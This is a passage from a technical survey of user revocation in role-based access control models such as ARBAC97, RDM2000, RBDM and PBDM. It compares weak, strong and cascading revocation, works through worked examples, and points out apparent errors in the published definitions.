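Absence is the most common of these cases and the most awkward for grant-dependent revocation. Members often delegate because they are going away, so the only person who can revoke the role is likely to be unavailable while someone else is using it. Cathy could revoke the role remotely if she could open a session while travelling, but she would first have to learn of the problem. Otherwise Mark keeps the role until the delegation expires, if she set a duration.

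If Cathy loses the role she delegated to Mark, RDM2000's default can leave no one able to revoke his membership, unless the person who removed her also takes over her delegations. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question how revoking an original assignment affects the delegation tree. In the 2004 version of RBDM1, a delegated membership ends automatically when the delegator loses the role. This prevents orphaned memberships, but it also removes people whose work the organisation still needs.

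The third case is worse for grant-dependent revocation than the first, because Cathy may have chosen Mark as an accomplice. Colleagues can see what he is doing but cannot stop him. In RDM2000, a security officer who responds by removing Cathy from PL1 may make matters worse, because she was the only user who could revoke Mark under the default rule.

Grant-independent revocation lets others remove Mark but does not stop Cathy from delegating to him again. To prevent that, the officer would need to end both Cathy's and Mark's memberships. The path version works here only because John comes before Cathy in the delegation path. If John were the malicious delegator, nobody earlier in the path could remove Cathy.

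Letting any original member revoke becomes a disadvantage when members are hostile to each other. Deloris can remove Mark to obstruct Cathy's work, and she does not have to give a reason. The police prototype logs the revoker's name and the time, which may deter her and would help a later investigation. It also notifies both users in the transaction, presumably Deloris and Mark in this case, so Cathy might learn of the revocation only when Mark told her. Cathy could then delegate PC1 to him again, and Deloris could revoke it again. Neither RBDM0 nor RDM2000 has a rule for ending such a dispute, so someone with authority over both women would have to settle it.

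## Weak and strong revocation in a role hierarchy

An authorized revocation can fail to remove any permissions. Suppose Bob is an explicit member of both basic engineer (E1) and the more senior role of production engineer (PE1). If an administrator removes him from E1, he keeps all of E1's permissions, because PE1 inherits them.

ARBAC97 has two operations for this. Weak revocation removes only Bob's explicit membership of E1. Strong revocation removes him from E1 and from every role senior to it. The administrator's choice depends on why Bob is leaving E1. If his membership is left over from before a promotion, weak revocation removes it without interrupting his work. If he is leaving the project, he must lose PE1 as well, so the administrator needs strong revocation.

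### Role ranges and can_revoke

The relation can_revoke ⊆ AR × 2^R authorizes both weak and strong revocation. A pair (x, Y) allows a member of administrative role x, or of an administrative role senior to x, to revoke users from any role in Y. Sandhu and colleagues write Y as a range in interval notation, where a square bracket includes the endpoint role and a round bracket excludes it.

| Administrative role | Range | Roles in the range |
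|---|---|---|
| Project security officer, Project 1 (PSO1) | [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 |
| Project security officer, Project 2 (PSO2) | [E2, PL2) | E2, PE2, QE2 |
| Department security officer (DSO) | (ED, DIR) | All eight roles in the two projects |
| Senior security officer (SSO) | [ED, DIR] | Those eight roles, ED and DIR |

PL1 and PL2 are the project lead roles, and DIR is the department director. DSO is senior to both project security officers, and SSO is senior to DSO.

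In the table, [x, y) must mean the set of roles r for which x ≤ r < y, and the examples clearly use it this way. The published definition reverses the inequalities, which would make [E1, PL1) empty, since no role is both junior to E1 and senior to PL1.

Ranges save work when the hierarchy grows. If the department adds a third project between ED and DIR, the DSO's range automatically includes the new project's roles, whereas someone would have to edit an explicit list of roles. However, a change to the hierarchy can also give an officer unintended power over some roles.

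A pair in can_revoke has no prerequisite condition, so an officer's power to revoke does not depend on the user's other roles. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding one. In their example, Bob is moving from the sales department to engineering and keeps his sales roles for a while. Once Bob is in ED, a condition could let the engineering DSO remove him from sales if he spends too much time there. But if a sales officer had the matching power over engineering roles, the result would depend on who acted first, because strongly revoking Bob from the other officer's department would end the membership that gave that officer authority over him. Sandhu and colleagues left conditions out because it was unclear whether they would be useful.

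### The two algorithms

When an administrator asks to weakly revoke user v from role x, the system takes three steps:

1. It checks whether v is an explicit member of x. If not, nothing happens.
2. It looks for a pair (b, Y) in can_revoke such that Y contains x and the administrator has b, or a role senior to b, active in the session.
3. If it finds such a pair, it deletes (v, x) from UA. Otherwise nothing happens.

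Strong revocation is a series of weak ones:

1. The system finds every role y ≥ x of which v is an explicit member.
2. It attempts to weakly revoke v from each of these roles, using the same session.
3. If all the attempts succeed, v loses all these memberships. If any fails, v keeps them all.

A user has the permissions of x exactly when he is an explicit member of x or of a role senior to it. Strong revocation therefore deletes the fewest memberships needed to remove those permissions. It still removes more than the permissions of x, since Bob also loses those that PE1 adds to E1. Because PE1 inherits from E1, ARBAC97 has no operation that would let him keep only the added permissions.

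### Alice and the four engineers

In the published example, Alice's only administrative role is PSO1, and she tries to revoke four engineers from E1. They are unrelated to the people with the same names in the police department. The last column gives the published results, and the weak revocations follow from the algorithm.

| User | Explicit roles | After weak revocation from E1 | After strong revocation from E1 |
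|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1, PE1 | PE1 | None of these |
| Cathy | E1, PE1, QE1 | PE1, QE1 | None of these |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | PE1, QE1, PL1 | No change |
| Eve | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | No change |

Alice can weakly revoke all four, because E1 is in her range. None of them loses any permissions, since each still belongs to at least one senior role.

Alice can strongly revoke Bob and Cathy because all their roles are in her range. Dave is also a project lead, and the round bracket in [E1, PL1) excludes PL1, so the attempt fails and he keeps all his roles. Strong revocation fails on Eve for the same reason. As a member of DSO, Alice could strongly revoke Dave, but she would need to be in SSO to do the same to Eve, the director. She would also have to activate the more senior role, because the algorithm considers only roles active in the session. Without these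 limits, a project security officer could remove the director of the department by revoking her from a basic engineering role.

The 1999 article by Sandhu and Bhamidipati uses different memberships to illustrate weak revocation. In its example, Bob belongs only to E1, so he loses both his membership and E1's permissions. Cathy belongs to PE1 and QE1 but not explicitly to E1, so weak revocation from E1 has no effect on her. The article's tables also show Dave becoming a director after Alice revokes him, once weakly and once strongly. These entries are almost certainly misprints, since neither algorithm can add a membership and the tables list the strong revocation as having no effect. Bhamidipati (2008) reprints them in *Architectures and Models for Administration of User-Role Assignment*.

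In the basic example, each officer can assign and revoke the same roles, but the model does not require this. Sandhu and colleagues also give a policy that lets a PSO1 member promote anyone in both PE1 and QE1 to project lead. If the department combined this policy with the revocation ranges above, Alice could promote Cathy to PL1 but could not reverse the promotion. Alice could then no longer strongly revoke Cathy from E1, just as she cannot strongly revoke Dave.

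### All-or-nothing and partial execution

Alternatively, an implementation could carry out the weak revocations that succeed and ignore those that fail. The ARBAC97 paper allows this, as does *The URA97 Model for Role-Based User-Role Assignment* (Sandhu and Bhamidipati, 1997). Sandhu and Bhamidipati's 1999 article instead uses "a cleaner all-or-nothing semantics".

A partly executed strong revocation never achieves what the administrator asked for. If one of the weak revocations fails, the user is still an explicit member of x or of a role senior to it, and so keeps x's permissions. Dave would lose three explicit memberships but no permissions, because he would still be a member of PL1, which inherits from the other three roles.

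Partial execution of a strong revocation can still remove other permissions. Suppose Ivan is an explicit member of ED, PE1 and PE2, and a department security officer (DSO) tries to strongly revoke him from ED. The DSO range excludes ED, so under the all-or-nothing rule Ivan keeps all three roles. With partial execution he loses PE1 and PE2 and keeps only the permissions of ED. This is much better than no change if the officer suspects him of misusing project data.

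Partial execution causes less obvious harm. If Dave later steps down as project lead, he will no longer have the production engineer membership that would have let him continue on the project. Alice may also see three successful deletions and assume that he has lost access. If the revocation is all-or-nothing, a failure leaves the records unchanged, so she can pass the request to the DSO.

Partial execution gives Alice no additional power, because she can always revoke Dave weakly from E1, PE1 and QE1 one at a time. All-or-nothing execution therefore seems the safer default, provided that the system tells her when a request has failed, so that she can make the individual revocations in an emergency.

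### Two versions of strong revocation

The 1999 article contains a second algorithm for strong revocation. It does not check each role separately but first works out a combined range:

1. Find every range in can_revoke that the administrator's active roles allow her to use and that contains x.
2. Combine these ranges into one set.
3. If the user is a member of a role senior to x that is outside this set, do nothing. Otherwise, remove the user from x and from all roles senior to it.

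Sandhu and Bhamidipati claim that the result does not depend on how an organisation divides the ranges. PSO1 could have one range, [E1, PL1), or several smaller ones that cover the same roles. The table shows a test of this claim in which Alice tries to strongly revoke Cathy from E1.

| PSO1's ranges | Combined range | Result with the combined range | Result with separate weak revocations |
|---|---|---|---|
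| [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 | Cathy removed | Cathy removed |
| [E1, PE1] and [E1, QE1] | E1, PE1, QE1 | Cathy removed | Cathy removed |
| [E1, E1], [PE1, PE1] and [QE1, QE1] | E1 | No effect | Cathy removed |

The claim is false for the last row. Only one of the three ranges contains E1, so step 1 discards the other two, which leaves Cathy's membership of PE1 outside the combined range. With separate weak revocations, the system looks for a suitable range for each role and finds all three ranges.

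The article presents the two algorithms as equivalent, and Bhamidipati's dissertation repeats both. The ARBAC97 paper gives only the version built from weak revocations, which is the better one to implement. The other version could be repaired for this case by having step 1 collect all the ranges Alice may use, whether or not they contain E1, and having step 3 check that E1 is in the combined set.

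The versions built from weak revocations also differ in one word. The ARBAC97 paper selects roles of which the user is an "explicit member", while the 1997 paper and the 1999 article use only "member". Suppose Cathy belongs explicitly to PE1 and QE1 and only implicitly to E1. Read literally, "member" includes her implicit membership in E1, so the system would also attempt a weak revocation there, which has no effect because she has no explicit membership to revoke. If the system counted that as a failure, it would cancel the whole request. The ARBAC97 wording avoids the problem by excluding E1.

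### Effects on junior roles

Revoking a user's membership in a role can also end their implicit membership in the roles below it. If Bob is an explicit member of PE1 alone, he is an implicit member of E1, ED and the general employee role, E. All three implicit memberships end when he loses PE1. If he were also an explicit member of E1, he would keep E1 and the roles below it. Cathy, who is in both PE1 and QE1, remains an implicit member of E1 if she loses only PE1, because QE1 is also senior to E1.

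Sandhu and colleagues state the general rule for both weak and strong revocation as Property 1 of the model. A user who loses explicit membership in role b also loses implicit membership in every role junior to b, except roles that are also junior to another role in which the user is still an explicit member.

An officer can therefore end memberships that she is not authorized to revoke directly. If PE1 is Bob's only explicit role, Alice can remove him from the whole department by revoking him from PE1, although ED is outside her range. This would not normally happen under the published policy, because Bob must already be in ED before Alice can assign him to a project role. But if the SSO has since weakly revoked him from ED, perhaps so that he can leave gradually, Alice's revocation also ends his remaining membership in ED.

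### The mirror image for permissions

PRA97, the part of ARBAC97 that assigns permissions to roles, has the same two operations, but strong revocation works down the hierarchy. It also removes the permission from junior roles, because the senior role would otherwise inherit it from them.

In PRA97, a permission p is explicitly assigned to role x if (p, x) is in PA, and implicitly assigned if PA contains (p, x′) for some role x′ junior to x. Weak revocation deletes only (p, x). Strong revocation deletes the explicit assignments of p to x and to every role junior to x, but has no effect if any of these deletions fails. The can_revokep relation determines which administrative roles may revoke permissions from which regular roles.

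Suppose E1 and PE1 are both explicitly assigned the permission to edit test results. In the published example, members of PSO1 may revoke permissions from PE1 and QE1 but not from E1. Alice, a member of PSO1, can weakly revoke the permission from PE1, but production engineers still inherit it from E1. Her strong revocation fails because she has no authority over E1. A department security officer's strong revocation would succeed because that officer can revoke permissions from all the project roles.

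The DSO's revocation would take the permission away from the members of E1 as well as the production engineers, and also from the quality engineers, who inherited it from E1. The project lead and the director would lose it too, unless they had it from another role or an explicit assignment. Strong revocation of a permission can therefore change what everyone on a project can do, unlike strong revocation of a user, which changes only that user's permissions.

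### Delegated memberships in RDM2000

Zhang and colleagues apply weak and strong revocation to delegated memberships. Weak revocation removes the user only from the delegated role. Strong revocation also implies a weak revocation from each senior role that the user holds by delegation. In the police department, suppose Cathy is a delegated member of both PL1 and DIR, which is senior to PL1. If John strongly revokes her from PL1, she also loses DIR.

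The implied revocations are always grant-independent, even if John chose a grant-dependent scheme for PL1, so under the formal definition of grant independence he must come before Cathy in the delegation path of each senior membership. Zhang and colleagues follow ARBAC97 in warning that the whole operation may have no effect if one implied revocation fails.

In RDM2000, a user may keep a role's permissions after strong revocation, because it removes only delegated memberships. Suppose Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark, and a security officer later assigns him to PL1. If Cathy strongly revokes him from PC1, he keeps PC1's permissions through PL1. This limit is reasonable, since a delegator should not be able to undo an officer's decision, but it makes strong revocation weaker in RDM2000 than in ARBAC97.

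Rule 9, which authorizes the implied revocations, appears to contain an error. It sets three conditions for removing a user from a role `r`:

- Someone has strongly revoked the user from another role, `r′`.
- `r` is senior to `r′`.
- The revoker has grant-independent authority to remove the user from `r′`.

The last condition tests the revoker's authority over the junior role, `r′`, when it should test authority over the senior role, `r`. As printed, the rule would let anyone with grant-independent authority over a user's membership in the junior role also remove that user from delegated senior roles.

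Replacing `r′` with `r` in the last condition would make the rule match the text, in which each implied revocation needs its own authorization. The rule would still apply to each senior role separately, so an implementation would need a further step to cancel the other revocations if one failed.

### Two delegators, two roles

Suppose Cathy, acting in PL1, delegates the junior role PC1 to Mark, and Deloris, an original member of PL1, then delegates the senior role PL1 to him. The delegations must happen in this order, because if Deloris had acted first, Mark would already have been an implicit member of PC1 and Cathy's delegation would have been invalid.

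Mark now has PC1's permissions in two ways. The table assumes that Rule 9 is corrected as above, that only users earlier in a delegation path may make a grant-independent revocation, and that the revocation relations contain all the necessary roles.

| Request | Result | Mark's remaining access |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy weakly revokes PC1 | Succeeds | PL1, including PC1's permissions |
| Cathy strongly revokes PC1 | No effect, because she is not in the path to his PL1 membership | Unchanged |
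| John strongly revokes PC1 | No effect, for the same reason | Unchanged |
| Deloris revokes PL1, weakly or strongly | Succeeds | PC1, through Cathy's delegation |
| Cathy revokes PC1 and Deloris revokes PL1 | Both succeed | Neither role |

No single user can remove both memberships. John, a director, delegated PL1 to Cathy, but Deloris's delegation starts from her own original membership and belongs to a different tree. Cathy and Deloris must both act, and each may be unaware of the other's delegation.

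The result changes if any original member of the delegating role may revoke. Both delegations came from someone acting in PL1, so John and Deloris could each remove Mark from both roles with one strong revocation. Under the uncorrected Rule 9, Cathy could too, even though she has no authority over the membership that Deloris gave him. A security officer whose ARBAC97 range included PC1 and PL1 could remove Mark from both roles in either case.

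Hagström and co-authors (2001), whom Zhang and colleagues cite when they introduce their own categories, use "strong" and "weak" differently. They study systems in which owners grant permissions, and their distinction depends on other grants to the same person rather than on a role hierarchy. If Alice and Charlie have both given Bob a permission, a strong revocation by Alice also overrides Charlie's grant, while a weak one leaves it in force. In ARBAC97 and RDM2000, strong revocation of Mark from PC1 extends to PL1 because PL1 is senior to PC1, not because someone else gave it to him.

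### Criticisms of ARBAC97's ranges

Crampton and Loizou argue in *Administrative Scope* that weak and strong revocation differ only if a user's explicit roles are not an antichain. An antichain is a set of roles in which none is senior to another. Bob's roles, E1 and PE1, are not an antichain because PE1 is senior to E1. Crampton and Loizou regard such combinations as redundant, since Bob's membership of PE1 already makes him a member of E1 through the hierarchy.

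Their claim holds if the administrator names one of the user's explicit roles. Because those roles form an antichain, none of the others is senior to the named role, so both operations delete only that membership. The claim fails if the administrator names an implicit role. For example, if Cathy's only explicit roles are PE1 and QE1, they form an antichain, but weak revocation from E1 does nothing while strong revocation removes her from both roles.

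Bhamidipati defends redundant memberships against a similar complaint by Sejong Oh and Ravi Sandhu, who proposed the later model URA02. He argues that a quality engineer with an explicit membership of E1 can activate the less powerful role for routine tasks. This defence is weak within RBAC96, which already lets users activate roles they hold implicitly. A better reason to keep the extra membership is that it survives the loss of the senior role. If Dave is an explicit member of PE1 as well as PL1, he can stop being project lead and continue as a production engineer without a new assignment.

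Crampton and Loizou also doubt that a range is the right unit of administration. They describe a hierarchy in which a role Y belongs only to Project 1 but lies outside the range from E1 to PL1, so no single range contains exactly the project's roles. Sandhu and colleagues point out that ranges can be combined to form any set of roles, so for revocation an organisation can solve this by giving PSO1 a second range, [Y, Y]. Strong revocation may still fail, depending on the algorithm. If Y is junior to PE1 and Bob belongs to both, a series of weak revocations can use both ranges, but the combined-range version would ignore the range containing PE1 and fail.

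Another objection is that can_revoke is a fixed part of the model, with no rule for changing it when the hierarchy changes. ARBAC97 prevents anyone from deleting a role that is an endpoint of a range, since the range would then refer to a role that no longer exists. For example, the department could not delete PL1 while PSO1's range was [E1, PL1).

The most serious criticisms concern RRA97, the part of ARBAC97 that changes the hierarchy. RRA97 relies on encapsulated ranges, which are meant to connect with the rest of the hierarchy only through their end points. Crampton and Loizou show that, under the published definition, no range containing a role between its end points can be encapsulated. If a role outside the range (x, y) is senior to a role inside it, the definition requires the outside role to be senior to y as well. But y is outside the range and senior to the roles inside it, and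 it cannot be senior to itself. Changing "senior" to "senior or equal" in the appropriate places solves the problem.

Even with that correction, only two of the thirteen hierarchy changes that Crampton and Loizou test succeed in ARBAC97, while eleven succeed in their own model, SARBAC. Their comparison includes one revocation of a user, from QE1, which succeeds in both models. The evidence against ranges is therefore much stronger for changing a hierarchy than for revoking memberships.

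SARBAC replaces can_revoke with administrative scope, which it calculates from the hierarchy. In the simplest version, a role s is in the scope of role r if s is junior or equal to r and every role senior to s is senior, junior or equal to r. The scope of PL1 contains E1, PE1, QE1 and PL1 itself. It does not contain ED, because E2 is senior to ED but neither senior nor junior to PL1. In an example of the full model, PSO1 has the same four roles in its scope. Alice could then remove Dave from all his roles in Project 1, but she still could not remove Eve from DIR.

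Because scope depends on the hierarchy, it can also shrink. If someone adds a role X between QE1 and DIR but outside PL1, the scope of PSO1 falls to PE1 and PL1, and Alice can no longer revoke anyone from QE1 or E1. Crampton and Loizou want to prevent an officer from making changes that have unexpected effects elsewhere, and this is a good reason to restrict Alice's power to rearrange QE1. But removing one user from QE1 does not affect the members of X, so there is less reason to restrict her power to revoke users. If a quality engineer starts misusing the role, Alice will have to find a more senior officer to remove him.

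## Revoking a role that has been delegated onward

Basic RBDM0 needs no rule for onward delegation because delegated members cannot delegate. If Alice, a professor, delegates her role to Bob, nobody else's membership depends on his, so revoking his membership deletes only the entry (Bob, professor) from UAD.

The two-step extension lets a delegated member delegate the role again. Suppose Alice delegates the professor role to Bob, and Dave delegates it to Sandy. Bob then delegates it to Charlie, whose membership goes into the third set, UADD. If Alice revokes Bob's membership, the extension does not specify whether Charlie keeps the role. UADD does not record who delegated the role to Charlie, so an implementation could only keep all second-step members or remove them all, including anyone to whom Sandy had delegated the role. Barka and Sandhu write that longer chains can be modelled in a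 similar way, but a separate set for each step would still not link members to their delegators. Elsewhere in the paper, they call cascading revocation "an awkward thing to deal with".

### Cascading and noncascading revocation

RDM2000 can resolve Charlie's case because its delegation relation, DLGT, links each delegated membership to the one it came from. A cascading revocation removes a delegated membership and all memberships delegated onward from it, while a noncascading revocation removes only that membership.

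In the police department, John, acting in DIR, delegated PL1 to Cathy and PC2 to David, and Cathy delegated PC1 to Mark and Lewis. The table shows what happens if John weakly revokes Cathy from PL1.

| | Cascading | Noncascading |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy | Loses PL1 | Loses PL1 |
| Mark and Lewis | Lose PC1 | Keep PC1 |
| David | Keeps PC2 | Keeps PC2 |
| Delegator of Mark and Lewis afterwards | None | John |

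A revocation can also be weak or strong, and grant-dependent or grant-independent. These three choices give eight types, which Zhang and colleagues label with four-letter codes.

| Strength and propagation | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent | What the revocation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, noncascading | WNDR | WNIR | One delegated membership |
| Strong, noncascading | SNDR | SNIR | That membership and the user's delegated memberships of senior roles |
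| Weak, cascading | WCDR | WCIR | One delegated membership and all those below it in the tree |
| Strong, cascading | SCDR | SCIR | All of the above |

The 2003 paper's prose gives the wrong meanings for four of these codes. For example, it describes SCDR as weak. However, the paper's Rules 6 and 7 use the codes with the meanings shown in the table.

The other types of revocation are built from weak noncascading revocation. A weak cascading revocation of Cathy consists of one weak noncascading revocation for her and one for each person below her. Zhang and colleagues authorize the additional revocations through Rule 8, which lets the system remove a user from a delegated role if someone has made a cascading revocation of any membership in the delegation path. The rule does not require the revoker to have authority over that user, so a weak cascading revocation, unlike a strong revocation,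 cannot fail because someone below Cathy is outside the revoker's authority.

Under the default grant-dependent rule, John cannot revoke Mark's role directly, because Cathy is Mark's delegator. He can do so indirectly through a cascading revocation of Cathy, but she and Lewis will lose their roles too.

Strong cascading revocation can leave some of a user's onward delegations in place. Zhang and colleagues define it as a strong noncascading revocation combined with a weak cascading one, both starting from the same membership. Suppose Cathy is a delegated member of DIR as well as PL1 and, acting in DIR, has delegated PC2 to Omar. If John makes a strong cascading revocation of Cathy from PL1, she loses both roles, and Mark and Lewis lose PC1. Omar keeps PC2, because the cascade covers only the memberships that came from PL1. The description of the prototype is less clear, because it repeats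 the revocation steps for each senior role, which might cascade from DIR as well. To remove every membership that stems from Cathy's delegations, an implementer should specify a cascade from every role she loses.

### Misconduct and transfers

In the 2001 version of the model, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a delegated member who leaks production secrets to an outsider. In the 2003 version, the example is Mark's transfer to another division. Neither person has delegated the role further, so cascading and noncascading revocation would have the same result in each example. The choice matters when the person losing the role has delegated it onward, as Cathy has.

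If Cathy has leaked information, John has reason to distrust the people she chose, and a cascading revocation removes them before he has investigated each one. If she has only moved to another division, Project 1 still needs Mark and Lewis, and a noncascading revocation lets them continue.

John may not know at first which case he is dealing with. An unnecessary cascade interrupts people's work until someone delegates their roles to them again, whereas leaving an accomplice in place may allow a leak that nobody can reverse. This favours cascading when the information is sensitive and the team is small. With a large team working around the clock, John might prefer to revoke only Cathy's role, become the delegator of her staff and review them individually.

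### Taking over the delegations

Noncascading revocation can leave what Zhang and colleagues call a "hole" in the tree. Mark's delegation path would still run through Cathy's membership of PL1, which no longer exists, so nobody could revoke him under grant-dependent revocation. As a possible solution, they suggest replacing (Cathy, PL1) with the revoker, (John, DIR), in every delegation she made from that role.

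John would be entitled to make these delegations himself, except to a recipient who no longer meets the prerequisite condition. Nobody in RDM2000 can delegate a role senior to their own, so John's role must be senior or equal to Cathy's, and any can_delegate rule that covered her also covers him. However, John may know little about the people he is now responsible for.

Mark was two steps from the root, and the takeover moves him to one. If a policy lets collaborators delegate up to a maximum depth of two, and Cathy gave Mark permission to delegate further, then removing Cathy lets him delegate PC1 to someone else, which the depth limit blocked before. An implementation could prevent this by keeping Mark's old depth when it changes his delegator.

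Wang and Osborn avoid the problem in their own model, where each delegation carries the number of further steps it allows. When someone removes a member from the middle of a chain, the system lowers this number by one for every later delegation in the chain. They consider such removals useful because people in the middle have usually passed the task on and a shorter chain is easier to manage.

The choice of who replaces a revoked delegator also affects who can revoke the role later. Suppose Mark has delegated PC1 to Nina, and John uses his grant-independent authority to remove Mark without a cascade. If the revoker takes over, John becomes Nina's delegator. Cathy is still project lead, but she is no longer in Nina's delegation path and so cannot revoke Nina's delegation under the path rule. Attaching Nina to Cathy, who was Mark's delegator, would keep Nina under the person most likely to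 supervise her work.

The 2001 paper has a more extreme example. Lejk, a director, delegates the project lead role to Linda, who delegates a junior role to Alice and Dongwa. Bill, an original project lead, then revokes Linda's role and takes over her delegations. Alice and Dongwa move into a tree that starts from Bill's membership, and their delegation paths no longer include Lejk. He loses any authority that depended on being in those paths, even though Linda could delegate to Alice and Dongwa only because he had delegated to her.

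Noncascading expiry raises the same question of who takes over, with no revoker to do so. If Cathy's membership expires, John is the natural successor because he delegated it to her, but the expiry rule does not specify a successor.

### Why RDM2000 has a tree

RDM2000 forbids delegating a role to an existing member, so each delegated membership has exactly one delegator. The delegator must already be a member, so a chain of delegations cannot return to its starting point. The delegations therefore form a tree. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the rule was meant to prevent cycles.

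Without the rule, two members could keep each other in a role. Suppose Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark, Mark delegates it to Lewis, and Lewis delegates it back to Mark. Cathy then revokes her delegation, but Mark and Lewis still have delegations from each other. If the system keeps anyone who has at least one delegator, both stay in the role without any connection to an original member. To remove them, the system would have to check whether each still has a chain of delegations from an original member.

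In a delegation tree, a cascading revocation can remove everyone below the revoked member, because none of them has another path to the role. But the tree cannot record that a second person needs the same member. If Deloris also needs Mark as a collaborator, John's cascading revocation of Cathy still removes Mark, and the system cannot warn Deloris because it has no record of her need.

Wang and Osborn allow several delegators and tell the delegations apart by labelling each with the number of further steps it allows. In their example, B and C both delegate to D, and B's delegation has the label 3. D's delegation to E has two labels, a 2 that follows from B's delegation and a 1 that follows from C's. E's delegation to F has the label 1. When B revokes its delegation to D, the system removes the 3, then the 2, then the label on E's delegation to F. F loses the delegation, but D and E keep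 theirs because of C's delegation.

The numbers do not always identify the source. If B and C had each allowed three further steps, any delegation D made based on either would have the label 2. Wang and Osborn say that the system can delete either of two identical labels. This is harmless if there are no other differences between them, but each label also has an expiry time and a set of constraints, so deleting the wrong one could leave E with C's task and B's end date. A unique identifier for each delegation would be safer.

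RDM2000 has a related ambiguity, because its assumption restricts delegation but not assignment. Suppose Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark, Mark delegates it to Nina, and a security officer then assigns Mark to PC1 directly. The pair (Mark, PC1) is now in both UAO and UAD. DLGT identifies Nina's delegator only by that pair, so it does not record whether her membership depends on Mark's delegated membership, his original one or both. If Cathy revokes Mark's delegated membership with cascading, he remains an original member, but the model does not specify whether Nina should remain a member too.

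### Limits on the size of the tree

The larger a delegation tree grows, the more damage a mistaken cascading revocation can do and the more people a bad delegator can bring in. RDM2000 limits the tree with both a maximum depth and a yes-or-no option on further delegation, because the option alone would let users decide the length of the chain.

The table shows how many delegated memberships one original member's tree could contain if everyone who can delegate does so to five people.

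| Maximum depth | All recipients may delegate further | One recipient in each group of five may |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 155 | 15 |
| 4 | 780 | 20 |

The yes-or-no option makes a large difference, but only if delegators use it sparingly. It does not restrict how many people one member can delegate to. If John delegated to 100 officers and forbade all of them to delegate further, the tree would have a depth of one and a width of 100. To limit width directly, an organisation could add a local rule that sets a maximum number of recipients for each member.

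### When the original member leaves

All the revocations so far start from a delegated membership. Someone could also revoke the original membership at the root of the tree. Zhang and colleagues end their 2003 paper by asking what should happen to the delegations in that case, and leave the question for future work.

Suppose a security officer removes John from DIR because he is retiring. RDM2000's revocation rules apply only to delegated memberships. If the department uses ARBAC97 for other memberships, such as John's, the officer can choose weak or strong revocation but can't cascade it to Cathy, David, Mark and Lewis, who all have roles that trace back to John.

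| Policy | Result for the four | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole tree | All lose their delegated roles | Stops work that the department still needs |
| Leave the tree as it is | All keep their roles | Nobody can make a grant-dependent revocation of Cathy or David |
| Transfer John's delegations to another director | All keep their roles | Someone must choose the director, and there may not be one yet |

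The takeover used after a noncascading revocation would have to change here, because the revoker is a security officer acting in an administrative role and delegations in RDM2000 must come from a regular role. The system would need to find another original member of DIR to take over the delegations, or wait for John's successor.

Barka and Sandhu had already chosen the first policy in their framework paper of December 2000. They describe a chain in which Alice delegates role *a* to Bob, a member of role *b*, and Bob delegates it to Charlie. Three events can start a cascade:

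- If Alice revokes Bob, Charlie also loses *a*.
- If Alice loses *a*, Bob and Charlie both lose it.
- If Bob loses *b*, which made him eligible for the delegation, he loses *a*, and so does Charlie.

These rules resolve the question about the root, but they are stated only in prose. Barka and Sandhu did not include multi-step delegation in the cases they chose to model.

### Automatic cascades in RBDM1

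RBDM1, the 2004 model for role hierarchies, keeps the same approach. If a security officer revokes Alice's membership of PL1, Bob automatically loses the PL1 membership she delegated to him. He also loses it if he stops being a production engineer, the role that made him eligible. Neither the officer nor Alice can choose a noncascading revocation.

An automatic cascade can remove a delegate even when the delegator still has the role's permissions. Suppose Deloris, a project lead (PL1), delegates PC1 to Lewis and then becomes a director (DIR). An officer later tidies the records by weakly revoking her explicit membership of PL1. She keeps all of PL1's permissions through DIR, but a system that starts a cascade whenever an explicit membership is revoked would remove Lewis. A better rule would cascade only if the delegator is no longer an original member of the role, explicitly or implicitly.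 Barka and Sandhu's rule does not make this distinction.

In the paper's most complicated example, Alice delegates PL1 to Bob and to Dave, and Dave also delegates it to Bob. If Alice revokes Bob, he loses the membership that came through Dave too, since Dave's authority came from her. This example also conflicts with the model, because Dave delegates a role that he received by delegation, and the paper's introduction rules out such two-step delegation. It still shows a choice that any model with several delegators has to make, since Alice may want to end every delegation to Bob that depends on her, or only the one she made herself.

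### Withdrawing part of a delegation in PBDM

The models above remove users from existing roles. PBDM, by Zhang and colleagues at George Mason University (Xinwen Zhang, who is not the designer of RDM2000), creates a separate role for each delegation. In the main example, John is a project leader who wants Jenny, a project member, to change the schedule and do the work of a programming engineer. He takes three steps:

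1. He creates a temporary delegation role, D1.
2. He assigns to D1 the permission to change the schedule and the programming engineer role.
3. He assigns Jenny to D1.

John owns D1 and can revoke the delegation in three ways. He can remove Jenny from D1, which leaves D1 in place for any other recipients. He can remove a permission from D1, so that Jenny keeps her programming work but can no longer change the schedule. Or he can delete D1. In RDM2000, the second option is available only if the remaining permissions already form a role.

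Jenny can delegate further by creating her own role, D2, from the permissions she received through D1. Zhang and his co-authors write that this leads to multi-step revocation but give no algorithm for it. Their definitions do require the owner of a delegation role to have every permission in it, so if John removes the schedule permission from D1 and Jenny has no other source for it, D2 can no longer contain it. The model does not specify whether the system should remove the permission from D2, delete D2 or refuse John's request.

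The definitions also allow the loops that RDM2000 prevents. Suppose Jenny delegates the schedule permission to Tom through D2, and Tom delegates it back to her through D3. If John then deletes D1, Jenny still has the permission through D3 and Tom still has it through D2. Both roles pass the test because each owner gets the permission from the other. A sample policy in the paper allows three steps of delegation for this permission, which appears to be enough for the loop. PBDM therefore needs to either ban users from receiving a permission twice or check that each permission can be traced to a regular role.

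Two extensions give administrators more control. PBDM1 divides each role into a regular part and a delegatable part, and a security administrator can move a permission from the delegatable part to the regular part. John could then still change the schedule himself but could not delegate the permission to do so. An administrator can also remove a user from both parts.

In PBDM2, delegation roles belong to other roles instead of to users. If John leaves, the delegation still has an owner, the project leader role. The question about the root therefore doesn't arise, but a security administrator has to make every delegation, which is work that RBDM0 and RDM2000 were meant to avoid.

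### Eager and lazy enforcement

A system can carry out a cascade immediately or leave most of it until later. Zhang and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches in the 2003 paper on RDM2000. The eager algorithm removes everyone when the revoker makes the request:

1. Remove Cathy from PL1.
2. Find every membership whose delegation path contains (Cathy, PL1).
3. Remove those memberships.

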